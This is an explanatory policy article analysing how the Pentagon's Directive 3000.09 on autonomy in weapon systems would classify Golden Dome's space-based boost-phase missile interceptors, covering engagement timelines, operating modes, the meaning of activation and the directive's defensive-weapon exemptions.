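# US autonomous weapons policy applied to space-based missile interceptors

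## Space-based interceptors and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that destroys a ballistic missile by flying into it. The United States is developing such weapons as part of Golden Dome, the homeland missile defense program that President Donald Trump began in January 2025. The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) ("the Directive"). The Directive matters for interceptors because a ballistic missile's motors burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor meant to hit the missile in that time may have to start toward it before anyone has weighed the decision.

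### How the weapon would work

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, trace space-based interceptors to a 1961 Air Force program, Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept, and then to Brilliant Pebbles, which grew out of President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Each Brilliant Pebbles satellite was to carry a kill vehicle (the part that collides with the missile) and its own sensor, so that it could spot a launch without help from a separate layer of satellites. Stein and colleagues regard Golden Dome's interceptors as more or less the same program, 35 years on. The main difference is the price of reaching orbit, which SpaceX and other companies have cut so far that Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, now has more than 10,000 satellites. Trump's executive order of January 27, 2025 called for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase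 intercept", meaning large numbers of interceptors that can strike a missile in the first minutes of its flight, while its rocket motors burn.

An engagement has six steps, which Scoles (2026) describes in *How Golden Dome’s space-based missile interceptors would work*: detect, track, assign, fire, home in and hit. Satellites sense the launch and send out an alert with data on the missile's path. People or software then have to judge whether the object is a threat and where it is heading, and choose an interceptor. That interceptor receives the order to fire and burns its motor toward a point where the two paths will cross. The interceptor, which Scoles calls "essentially a big bullet", finds the missile by the bright infrared glow of its exhaust and does its damage by colliding with it.

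The assignment step is fairly simple against a single missile, but it may be the hardest of the six steps against a large attack. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes a case with hundreds of launches, each within reach of several interceptors. The system would have to decide which interceptor takes which missile, which missiles to leave for later layers of defense, and which apparent launches are decoys or debris. Each interceptor can be used only once, so a wrong assignment wastes it.

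Defenders prefer to hit a missile in its boost phase because it is bright, far from its target and still in one piece. Once the motors stop, the glow disappears, and the stage that carries the warheads can begin to release them along with decoys. Stein and colleagues give the example of a Russian SS-18 hit just before it releases the last of its ten warheads, when nine are already on their way. If the interceptor hits the booster earlier, a warhead can survive the collision and fall short of its target, perhaps on an allied country. To keep the warhead off friendly territory, the interceptor usually has to arrive between several seconds and several tens of seconds before the motors burn out.

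A missile's short burn leaves the defender little time. US officials put the burn of North Korea's Hwasong-15 at 289 seconds. Stein and colleagues calculate 245 to 264 seconds for the SS-18, and Russian data on a space launcher derived from the Topol, a solid-fuel missile, give 186 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that an adversary could build a missile that burns out in 100 seconds. The defender has to subtract from these times the interceptor's flight time and the delay before it fires, which Stein and colleagues model at 15, 30 or 45 seconds. Opponents and supporters of the interceptors roughly agree on how fast they would have to act. Stein and colleagues, who consider them a poor choice for American security, write that the 15-second case would leave "functionally no decision time". Gopalaswamy and Dant, who call Golden Dome the right program, see no time in a large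 attack for a human to decide on each shot.

The short window also explains why the plans involve so many satellites. An interceptor can cover only the distance it flies in the time available, and at any moment most of the constellation is over the wrong part of the Earth. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Scoles interviewed, estimates that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on the globe, which is enough for one incoming missile. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that about 7,800 would be needed for ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together. Whoever supervises such a constellation would be responsible for thousands of weapons at once.

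### Where the program stands

No operational space-based interceptor exists yet, and the Pentagon has published no architecture for the system. The Space Force has agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, to prototype interceptors by 2028. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the agreements as a prize competition with four milestones. On August 11, 2026, General Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer in charge of Golden Dome, announced that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone. It consisted of ground tests, such as moving data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft propulsion systems. Not every company had to demonstrate the same things.

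Flight tests begin in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a team must launch an interceptor to a designated location in space. The Space Force will pay $126 million for this, plus another $40 million to the first company to do it. Reaching a set point is much easier than hitting a missile under thrust, and the reported test goals don't cover who or what gives the order to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant looked through the awards for a rule connecting sensor to shooter, or a test of one, and found none. In their view, the government has bought the sensors and is buying the interceptors, but has not yet bought a means of deciding when to fire.

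The executive order called for a defense against missile attacks from peer, near-peer and rogue adversaries. On September 17, Guetlein narrowed the program's stated mission, saying Golden Dome's priority is "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on the country's strategic decision-makers. The first stage, due by 2028, will link existing capabilities for this narrower mission. The second, due by 2035, will rely on next-generation technology and seems to include the interceptors. The mission has some bearing on control, because a decapitation strike targets people who might have to authorize the defense.

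Funding is the most immediate constraint. Congress appropriated $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors in July 2025. Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) reports that the program had committed nine-tenths of its funds by August 2026. Trump requested another $18 billion for Golden Dome in fiscal 2027 through a budget reconciliation bill, but Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that the money was unlikely to come. Gopalaswamy and Dant report the program's own warning that a fiscal 2027 impasse could halt it. Contracts to produce a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office judges one feasible.

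Guetlein also said on September 14 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant object that this doesn't settle who decides when to change the level of automation, or which engagements the system may then carry out on its own. The Pentagon's general policy on these questions of authority is in the Directive.

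### What the Directive is

The Directive is an internal order that binds every part of the Pentagon, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. Congress did not enact it, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It does not directly bind the 12 interceptor companies, but it affects them through the Space Force, which must follow it when developing, buying, testing, fielding or using a weapon with autonomous functions.

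The Directive makes no exception for space. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, and its glossary mentions space platforms alongside those on land, at sea and in the air. It therefore covers an armed satellite but not an unarmed warning satellite taken alone.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the Directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It set policy for developing and using autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that its guidelines were meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Directive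 lists causes of failure ranging from human error and bad code to jamming, decoys and cyberattack. Patriot air defense launchers, for example, fired in error in 2003. An orbiting interceptor could similarly strike a civilian space launch or a research rocket, and Stein and colleagues name both as risks of a system that fires within 15 seconds. Under the Directive's 2023 definition, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission.

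The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 largely because it must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then its director of emerging capabilities policy, attributed the timing to that requirement, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The Defense Department's announcement also cited changes in the department and in the world.

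Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, reviewed the reissued version line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He shows that it kept the core of the old one, including the definition of an autonomous weapon, the standard of human judgment, the senior review and the power to waive it. Much of the new material is procedural. A working group now advises programs on whether they need a review, a flow chart helps them decide, and the directive explicitly applies the department's 2020 principles for ethical AI. More substantively, the reissue defines "specific target group", a term that helps to separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document. The reissue also widened an exemption for defensive weapons, which no longer have to be in the same place as the people they protect. It loosened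 the standard for testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as expected and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does.

The rule's text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and annual reviews. No revised version seems to have appeared publicly since.

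### What the Directive does not require

The Directive does not ban any class of weapon. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots criticized it for this, saying, "It's not a policy of self-restraint."

The Pentagon's rule does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume that US policy does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) attributes the confusion to differences between academic and Pentagon terminology. Academic writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who has to approve an engagement, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. The Pentagon classifies weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous or autonomous. The first category roughly matches "in the loop", and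 the second is closest to "on the loop".

The Directive uses neither phrase, and its structure points the same way. It defines weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and then sets out how officials may approve them. A rule that demanded a person's choice of every target would have no use for that procedure. When Guetlein promises "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, then, he is describing a way of running Golden Dome that the Directive does not impose. (A separate statute, from 1987, does address human decisions in boost-phase defense.)

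The Directive sets a general standard instead of a loop requirement. The department must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design duty concerns the use of force in general and does not mention individual shots. A commander who decides in advance when an interceptor constellation may fire, and at what, could arguably meet the standard. One could reply that judgment exercised months earlier, by someone who has not seen the launch in question, is too limited to be appropriate. The Directive's wording does not settle which reading is correct.

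The standard is deliberately vague and has no formal or agreed definition. In a 2016 statement cited by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained that this is because the right level of human judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. The relevant factors include the weapon's function, the ways it might fail and the time available to engage. In boost-phase defense, a window of two or three minutes is a reason both to accept less human involvement in each shot and to put tighter limits on what the system may shoot at.

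### The order in which the Pentagon applies it

The flow chart in the Directive amounts to three steps. Officials first classify the weapon. If it will engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The Directive lists this as the first of its exemptions, but the chart places it at the top. A weapon is also exempt at this step if it does not differ substantially from one already reviewed. An interceptor's classification depends on whether an operator or the software selects the target missile.

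If the weapon is autonomous, officials check the remaining exemptions. Two cover operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment rather than people to defend certain installations, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force, so it does not apply to a weapon that works by collision. It is much less clear whether defending a whole country from orbit fits either of the first two.

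A weapon that fits no exemption goes to senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. All three officials in each review must approve, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. If they refuse, the chart's instruction is not to develop or field the system. Horowitz noted that the Directive does not cover science and technology work, the laboratory research and field experiments that come before formal development, so a company may be able to build and fly a prototype interceptor before any of these officials has to review it.

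## Whether an orbiting interceptor counts as an autonomous weapon

The same satellite could be a semi-autonomous weapon under one operating procedure and an autonomous weapon under another, because the classification depends on who selects the target, not on the hardware.

### The definitions

Under the Directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, if they don't need operator input after activation. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is therefore a kind of autonomous weapon. Its design must let operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon fails.

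A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so software can't make that selection. Target selection means "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". A specific target group is a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class of targets doesn't qualify, and neither does a specific type, such as a model of aircraft.

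The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the department intends it to do. An interceptor seems to meet both definitions if its software could choose its own targets but officials plan to use it only against missiles that operators choose. In most such cases, intention determines whether the weapon needs senior review, because the exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously. An autonomous capability that the department doesn't plan to use would therefore probably not trigger a review, but a planned autonomous mode could.

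The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the rule, defined target selection as "the determination that" a target "is to be engaged", which plainly describes a decision. The current definition instead uses "identification", which is closer to recognition, and the Directive lets semi-autonomous weapons use software for "identifying potential targets". The words "for engagement" in the definition seem to distinguish selecting a target from identifying a potential one. Software that labels an object as a probable ballistic missile has identified a potential target, but it selects that target only when it puts the object on the list for interceptors to attack.

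### Four ways to run the same interceptor

The table applies these definitions to four ways of controlling one interceptor.

| Operating mode | What a person decides | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection | Which missile to attack, one at a time | Semi-autonomous |
| Salvo approval | Whether to attack a detected salvo as a whole | Semi-autonomous if the salvo is a specific target group, otherwise autonomous |
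| Veto | Whether to stop an attack that the software has chosen | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the veto works in time |
| Advance authorization | When to enable the system, and which launch signatures it may attack | Autonomous, and operator-supervised only if someone can still stop it in time |

If the operator selects each target individually, software can do nearly everything else. The Directive lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, including tracking potential targets, cueing them to operators, prioritizing selected targets, deciding when to fire and homing in. The list doesn't include matching an interceptor to a missile, but it is open-ended, and choosing the interceptor is different from choosing the target. The operator must keep control over the decision to select a target, but the Directive sets no minimum time for that decision. An operator who approves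 each recommendation two seconds after it appears has probably selected the target, but may not have exercised an appropriate level of human judgment, which is a separate requirement.

Contractors have described something close to this arrangement. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes Dan Wald, director of artificial intelligence at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, on a "smart fire control" that would recommend intercepts. Wald thought it could cut the crew from a dozen people to "two men in a can", and called this moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Classification under the Directive depends less on that label than on whether an interceptor would fire if the two people did nothing. The weapon is autonomous if it would and semi-autonomous if it would not.

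The closest comparison in service is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, whose interceptors wait in silos in Alaska and California. By the usual account, an Army crew orders each launch, using tracks and firing solutions that computers supply. That makes the system semi-autonomous, even though each interceptor releases a kill vehicle that finds its target with its own sensor and that nobody steers. The crew has more time than it would if it had to hit missiles while their motors were burning, because ground-based interceptors attack warheads in midcourse, the long coast through space after the motors stop, which takes around 20 minutes for an intercontinental missile. The system is also meant to stop a small attack. One attendee at the industry day told Defense One that planners used to expect a handful of missiles, or a dozen or so, from North Korea or Iran, and now have to consider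 hundreds from Russia or China. An orbiting interceptor could follow the same procedure and have the same classification, but the number of missiles and the short burn create pressure to stop having people select each target.

Approving a salvo as a group would relieve some of that pressure. Suppose satellites detect 12 missiles rising from one field within 40 seconds, and an operator approves an attack on all 12. The salvo resembles a flight of aircraft because it is discrete and the operator has seen it. It can still be a specific target group if a few of the objects turn out to be decoys, since the glossary requires only *potential* targets.

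The thirteenth missile is the difficult case, because if it launches a minute after the approval, the operator has not seen it. A broader order covering every launch from that field in the next ten minutes would include it, but only by description. The glossary's examples are all sets of things that exist together when the operator selects them, which suggests that a list of tracks qualifies and an open description doesn't. A short window on a single missile field could also be considered discrete, because it has limits in space and time, and the Directive doesn't settle the question. It does rule out an order to attack every missile of a given type, such as every Hwasong-15, because a specific type of target isn't a group. The 2012 version left "specific target group" undefined, which gave more room for such an order. Under the current wording, the cautious practice would be to ask the operator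 to approve each new wave, but in a large attack the waves might be seconds apart.

In veto mode, the software selects a missile, shows its choice to an operator and fires when a countdown ends unless the operator vetoes the shot. An interceptor in this mode is an autonomous weapon, because the definition covers weapons that operators can override but that don't need their input. The operator's silence doesn't count as a selection, since the interceptor fires whether the operator agrees, has looked away or has lost the display. The weapon is also operator-supervised if the operator can veto the shot early enough to prevent unacceptable damage, which is doubtful in the boost phase. If the veto comes too late, the weapon is still autonomous but doesn't qualify for the exemptions for supervised defenses.

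Advance authorization is the clearest case of autonomy. During a crisis, a commander enables the constellation with rules for a launch's origin and infrared signature, and the software then attacks whatever matches. Some experts think Golden Dome will need something like this. According to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025), Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, believes that defense against massed missile attacks requires command and control that makes decisions without human input.

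A commander who authorizes an interceptor in advance to engage any missile with a certain signature from a certain region has activated the weapon and set limits on it, but hasn't selected its targets. A defender of advance authorization could say that the commander selected the targets by describing them. But the description defines a class of missiles, and those missiles may not exist when the commander signs the order. Activating the weapon and setting limits on it may still satisfy the Directive's general standard of human judgment.

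### When an orbiting weapon is "activated"

The Directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both start from the moment of activation, but the Directive doesn't define "activation". The moment is fairly obvious for a torpedo because it comes close to launch. But an interceptor reaches orbit long before any attack, and may run its sensors and make small course corrections for years.

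Activation could mean commissioning (when controllers switch the satellite on in orbit), the order that enables the constellation to fire, or the order that sends one interceptor at one missile. The choice of meaning doesn't matter when an operator selects each target individually, because the operator makes that selection under all three. A ground-based interceptor also sits on alert for years, but that doesn't make it autonomous, because it stays in its silo until a crew launches it.

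The meaning of "activation" does matter for advance authorization. If activation means commissioning, the commander's enabling order comes afterwards and could count as "further intervention by an operator", which would put the constellation outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. That reasoning is too broad, because it would also exclude any autonomous weapon with a safety catch. Reading activation as the order to fire is also a problem, because the software gives that order in veto mode and under advance authorization, so no person would ever activate the weapon.

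Activation most sensibly means the enabling order. Another part of the Directive supports this reading by requiring interfaces to give operators "clear procedures" to "activate and deactivate system functions". Activation in this sense means turning on individual functions, which operators can later turn off. For classification, an interceptor is then active once someone has turned on its ability to choose targets or to attack targets it receives.

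This reading leaves open how long an enabling order may last. The Directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, which limits each engagement but not how long the order stays in force. A constellation that a commander enabled in one crisis could still be active in the next, under someone else's command, and it would be hard to say whose intentions applied. A program could avoid this by having orders lapse unless a commander renews them, though the Directive doesn't require it.

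### Whether the homing clause covers the kill vehicle

Under the Directive, a kill vehicle is not autonomous merely because nobody steers it in its last seconds. A semi-autonomous weapon may home in on a selected target by itself. A separate clause covers "fire and forget" munitions and those that lock on to a target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view (the "acquisition basket" in the glossary) are ones an operator selected.

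A kill vehicle that flies toward a predicted point and then looks for the glow of a rocket motor fits this clause well, as long as an operator chose the missile. Against a single launch, the basket will probably contain only one burning missile. Against a salvo from one field, it may contain several, and the kill vehicle could home in on a neighboring missile. That doesn't affect the classification if the operator approved the salvo as a group. If the operator selected only one missile, the procedures would have to make a wrong lock unlikely, for example by giving the kill vehicle a precise enough track. The clause doesn't require certainty, so an occasional mistake would not make the interceptor an autonomous weapon.

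The clause gets harder to apply later in the missile's flight. According to slides that Defense One obtained, program officials want interceptors that can hit missiles at every stage from liftoff through midcourse, and hypersonic weapons as they glide. In midcourse the basket may hold warheads, decoys and a spent rocket stage, and the kill vehicle has to pick one. This is probably permissible identification, despite its resemblance to target selection, if the operator selected the missile along with everything it released, because those objects form a discrete group. The same problem arises with the ground-based interceptors.

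The clause does not cover an interceptor in veto mode or under advance authorization, because it applies to weapons that seek a target an operator has already selected, and in these modes no operator has selected one. Calling the kill vehicle a munition would not exempt it either, since the Directive expressly applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection".

### Whether the weapon includes the software on the ground

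The Directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". This could matter a great deal for Golden Dome, because the software that assigns interceptors to missiles may run on the ground or on other satellites.

There is a case for treating that software as separate from the weapon, because it serves many weapons and doesn't look like a part of any one of them. In *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, Guetlein (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that Golden Dome is "not a single or static weapon system" but a "system of systems" whose components can all operate independently. A coalition of companies is building its command and control, while a separate prize competition is producing the interceptors. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*, he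 described closing the fire control loop across interceptors from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps.

If officials accepted this separation, neither the ground software nor the interceptor would be an autonomous weapon system. The software would select targets but wouldn't be a weapon, and the interceptor would engage targets without selecting them. The interceptor wouldn't be semi-autonomous either, because no person would have chosen its target. The Directive would cover a Brilliant Pebbles satellite with its own sensor and enough software on board to choose a target, but a company could take the same satellite out of the Directive's reach by moving that software to the ground.

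The wording of the Directive counts against this result. It lists the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate, including cueing targets to operators and prioritizing them. Fire control computers usually do these jobs outside the munition, so the list would make little sense if the computers weren't part of the weapon system. Senior reviewers must also examine a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", and the Directive doesn't limit where that logic runs.

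The definition of "weapon system" supports the same conclusion. The Directive relies on the *DoD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* for that definition. Editions of the dictionary from the 2010s define a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel that make them self-sufficient. An interceptor that can't fire until it receives a target from the ground is not self-sufficient without the software that sends the target.

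Software that chooses targets and orders interceptors to fire is better read as part of the weapon system. The exclusion more plausibly covers software that only tracks launches and sends warnings to many users. Software that recommends targets falls in between, but its status hardly affects the classification, because a person still selects the targets.

Officials are more likely to classify each part separately as they buy it than to adopt the narrow reading openly. According to Arms Control Today, Guetlein described the interceptors' first milestone as settling the design and doing "component-level testing". In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said the first large-scale Golden Dome tests were meant to validate software and "sensor-to-shooter linkages" that may differ from today's. An interceptor that flies alone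 at a target a person has entered looks semi-autonomous. It may later become part of an autonomous weapon, without any change to the satellite, when someone connects it to software that enters the targets.

### A system that switches between modes

Guetlein's public remarks suggest that Golden Dome won't have one fixed level of automation. His September promise of a human in the loop applied only to peacetime, and automation would increase as a threat grew. According to Defense Daily, he said he wants to let the warfighter choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", because a fight may become too fast for people to keep up.

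Guetlein was describing command and control as a whole, and he did not single out the orbiting interceptors in either remark. The steps he listed to Defense Daily include choosing the best weapon for each threat, closing the fire control loop and carrying out the defensive action, so fully automating them would include firing, though "fully automated" could in principle apply only to sorting data. Of the four modes, he seems to have in mind individual selection for peacetime and something like veto mode or advance authorization for a large attack.

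The Directive counts weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation" as autonomous when it sets out which weapons need senior approval. It also limits the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons to those without any intended autonomous mode. An interceptor with an autonomous crisis setting is therefore an autonomous weapon for the purpose of review, even if operators select each target for ten years and never use that setting. It can avoid senior review only if its autonomous use fits one of the other exemptions. The 2012 version had no express rule for weapons with both kinds of mode, so a program could more easily have argued that its weapon was semi-autonomous because it normally operated that way.

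Because of the word "intended", officials could still describe the first interceptors as weapons that only attack missiles an operator has selected, and add an autonomous mode later through a software update. The update would then need senior approval unless an exemption applied, because the Directive requires it for an autonomous weapon made by modifying a non-autonomous one. Guetlein's remarks would make it harder to argue that nobody had intended the autonomous mode from the start.

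The same rules partly answer Gopalaswamy and Dant's question about who may change the level of automation. Combatant commanders, who lead US forces in operations, must use a weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They may not use or modify it outside the exemptions without specific approval. A commander therefore can't add a more automated setting during an attack. Once officials have approved a range of settings, though, the Directive doesn't specify who changes them, or on what evidence. Gopalaswamy and Dant mention two difficult cases: a track that could be either a launch or debris, and an adversary who has learned what makes the system shift toward automation.

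They propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds and without a human decision. Rules written in advance can therefore work at machine speed, at least after practice on thousands of real launches. The warning system is a weaker model for firing interceptors, because a false alarm sends people to shelters, while a mistaken engagement could destroy another country's space rocket.

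### When communications fail

An enemy planning a large missile attack would have good reason to jam or damage the links to the interceptors first. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they did not select and engage targets that an authorized operator hadn't previously selected. The glossary's definition of an unmanned platform included space platforms, so the rule would have covered an orbiting interceptor whose operator selected individual targets. It would have let an interceptor already on its way to a selected missile continue after losing contact, but not pick another target.

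In the 2012 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the rule on lost communications applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. It didn't require an autonomous weapon to stop choosing targets when its link failed, so an interceptor authorized in advance could have kept choosing them without contact.

The 2023 version of the Directive omits the rule and does not directly replace it, but the omission has limited practical effect. For example, engineers might design an interceptor to follow an operator's target selections while the link works and to choose its own targets when the link fails. The interceptor would count as autonomous because the fallback is an intended autonomous mode. The 2012 version prohibited this design for semi-autonomous weapons. The current version allows it, but places the weapon in the category that requires senior review unless another exemption applies.

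The definition of an operator-supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to stop engagements even when the weapon fails, and the Directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. An interceptor that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with its operators doesn't seem to meet that definition, unless they can reach it another way or its design keeps the damage acceptable without them. A designer who wants the supervised classification therefore has a reason to make the interceptor stop engaging targets when it loses contact, but an enemy could then disable the defense by jamming its communications.

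## Whether the exemptions for defensive weapons cover orbiting interceptors

An interceptor that selects its own targets needs senior review unless its intended use fits one of the Directive's exemptions. The most relevant exemption covers automatic defenses that operators supervise, such as the guns and missiles that protect ships and bases. The Pentagon widened it in 2023, so a program office can now make an argument for exempting an orbiting interceptor that the 2012 wording did not support. That argument is probably wrong for a weapon that defends the whole country.

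### How the exemptions changed in 2023

The Directive lists four kinds of weapon that don't need senior review (paragraph 1.2.d), up from three in the 2012 version.

| Exemption | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but on an unmanned platform they must not pick new targets if communications fail | Exempt if the department intends no autonomous mode |
| Supervised local defense | Any target except humans, in defense of manned installations and, from on board, manned platforms | Materiel targets only, in defense of installations with personnel and platforms with people on board, including over a network |
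| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Materiel targets only, with no requirement that the defense be local or the attack time-critical |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Materiel targets, with electronic attack as an example | Materiel targets, with no example |

The change from excluding humans to specifying "materiel" makes little difference to missile defense. The 2012 version let supervised weapons attack targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the current one allows only "materiel targets", the military's term for equipment. Scharre considers the two the same in substance and lists aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles among the targets such a weapon may attack. Equipment can have people in it, as Breaking Defense noted of enemy tanks. Human Rights Watch complained in a 2023 review that the Directive distinguishes between targeting people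 and equipment mainly by loosening the rules for equipment. It accepted that an exemption for local defense "may be legitimate", but objected that the Pentagon can still approve weapons that target people.

The networked-defense wording matters much more. The 2012 exemption covered "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms". According to Scharre, this meant that the weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The current version includes "networked defense where the autonomous weapon system is not co-located with the installation", as well as networked defense of ships and other crewed platforms. Breaking Defense connects the change to the Pentagon's effort to disperse its defenses and run them over a network. A launcher could then defend a base on the next hill, using a radar somewhere else.

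A new exemption covers supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels". Scharre found it interesting that the drafters left out the conditions that apply to defending people. As written, the Directive gives more freedom to weapons that defend these vehicles, because the weapon doesn't have to be for local defense and the attack doesn't have to be time-critical or a saturation attack (one with more incoming weapons than the defense can handle).

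Most descriptions of the 2023 revision play down changes such as the wider exemptions. In the Pentagon's own announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) reported that the core of the directive was unchanged. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that the update clarified the policy rather than substantially changing it. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, as saying that the text "doesn't change the approval requirements". He was explaining, correctly, that the working group would assist the senior reviewers without replacing them. But wider exemptions change which weapons need senior review. In Scharre's example, the department once needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed vessel, and now it doesn't.

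### The weapons that the local-defense exemption describes

The exemption for supervised local defense fits weapons that the United States already had in service when it wrote the 2012 version. The simplest is the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the Navy has deployed on ships since 1980. A person normally controls the gun directly, but if more threats arrive than a person can track and engage, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that fires faster than any human could (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Navy ships have used it in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. The Army put a version of the gun on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases.

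The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis fire missiles instead of bullets, but they have a similar automatic mode for large salvos. The policy covers Patriot but excuses it from senior review. Patriot needs the exemption for local defense because its autonomous mode rules out the one for semi-autonomous weapons. An early news report on the 2012 version, *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones*, described this less exactly, placing Patriot outside the policy altogether because it still required human supervision.

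These weapons typically defend something specific at short range. A Phalanx crew knows which ship it is protecting before turning on the automatic mode, and the gun reaches only a mile or two. An incoming missile's path toward the ship is some evidence of its purpose. The weapon's supervisors are usually on the ship or near the base, so they can see what it is doing and will suffer if it fails.

Patriot and Aegis don't always fit this description. In 1991 American crews operated Patriot batteries to defend Israeli cities, which are not installations in the ordinary sense. Some Aegis ships carry the SM-3, an interceptor that hits ballistic missiles in space and can protect territory hundreds of miles from the ship. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it would count an automatic SM-3 engagement to protect a distant city as local defense. If it would, supporters of a broad exemption for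 Golden Dome would have a much better precedent than the Phalanx.

Horowitz describes the exempt weapons as ones that "protect military bases and ships" and have existed for decades. He writes that the department left them out of the extra review because its ordinary processes are enough to make them safe. That reason depends partly on experience with the weapons. The Navy has used the Phalanx for more than 40 years, but nobody has operated a constellation of boost-phase interceptors.

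### The conditions an interceptor meets easily

A boosting ballistic missile is clearly a materiel target. The interceptor might hit a civilian space rocket by mistake, perhaps one with astronauts on board, but its targets would still count as materiel because the exemption depends on what the department intends the weapon to attack. The risk of such a mistake is still a good reason to review the weapon.

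An intercontinental missile attack is also time-critical on any plausible reading, because the missile's motors burn for only a few minutes. The Directive requires the attack to be either time-critical *or* a saturation attack, so a single missile is enough to meet this condition. A large Russian or Chinese salvo would probably be both.

The words "attempted" and "attacks" narrow the exemption. North Korea tests long-range missiles, and several countries launch satellites on rockets that resemble them. Neither activity is an attempted attack on the United States, but an advance authorization based only on a launch's signature and origin would cover both. To stay within the exemption, the department would have to intend the weapon only for intercepting attacks and provide some way of distinguishing them from other launches, such as limiting the automatic mode to a war that has already begun.

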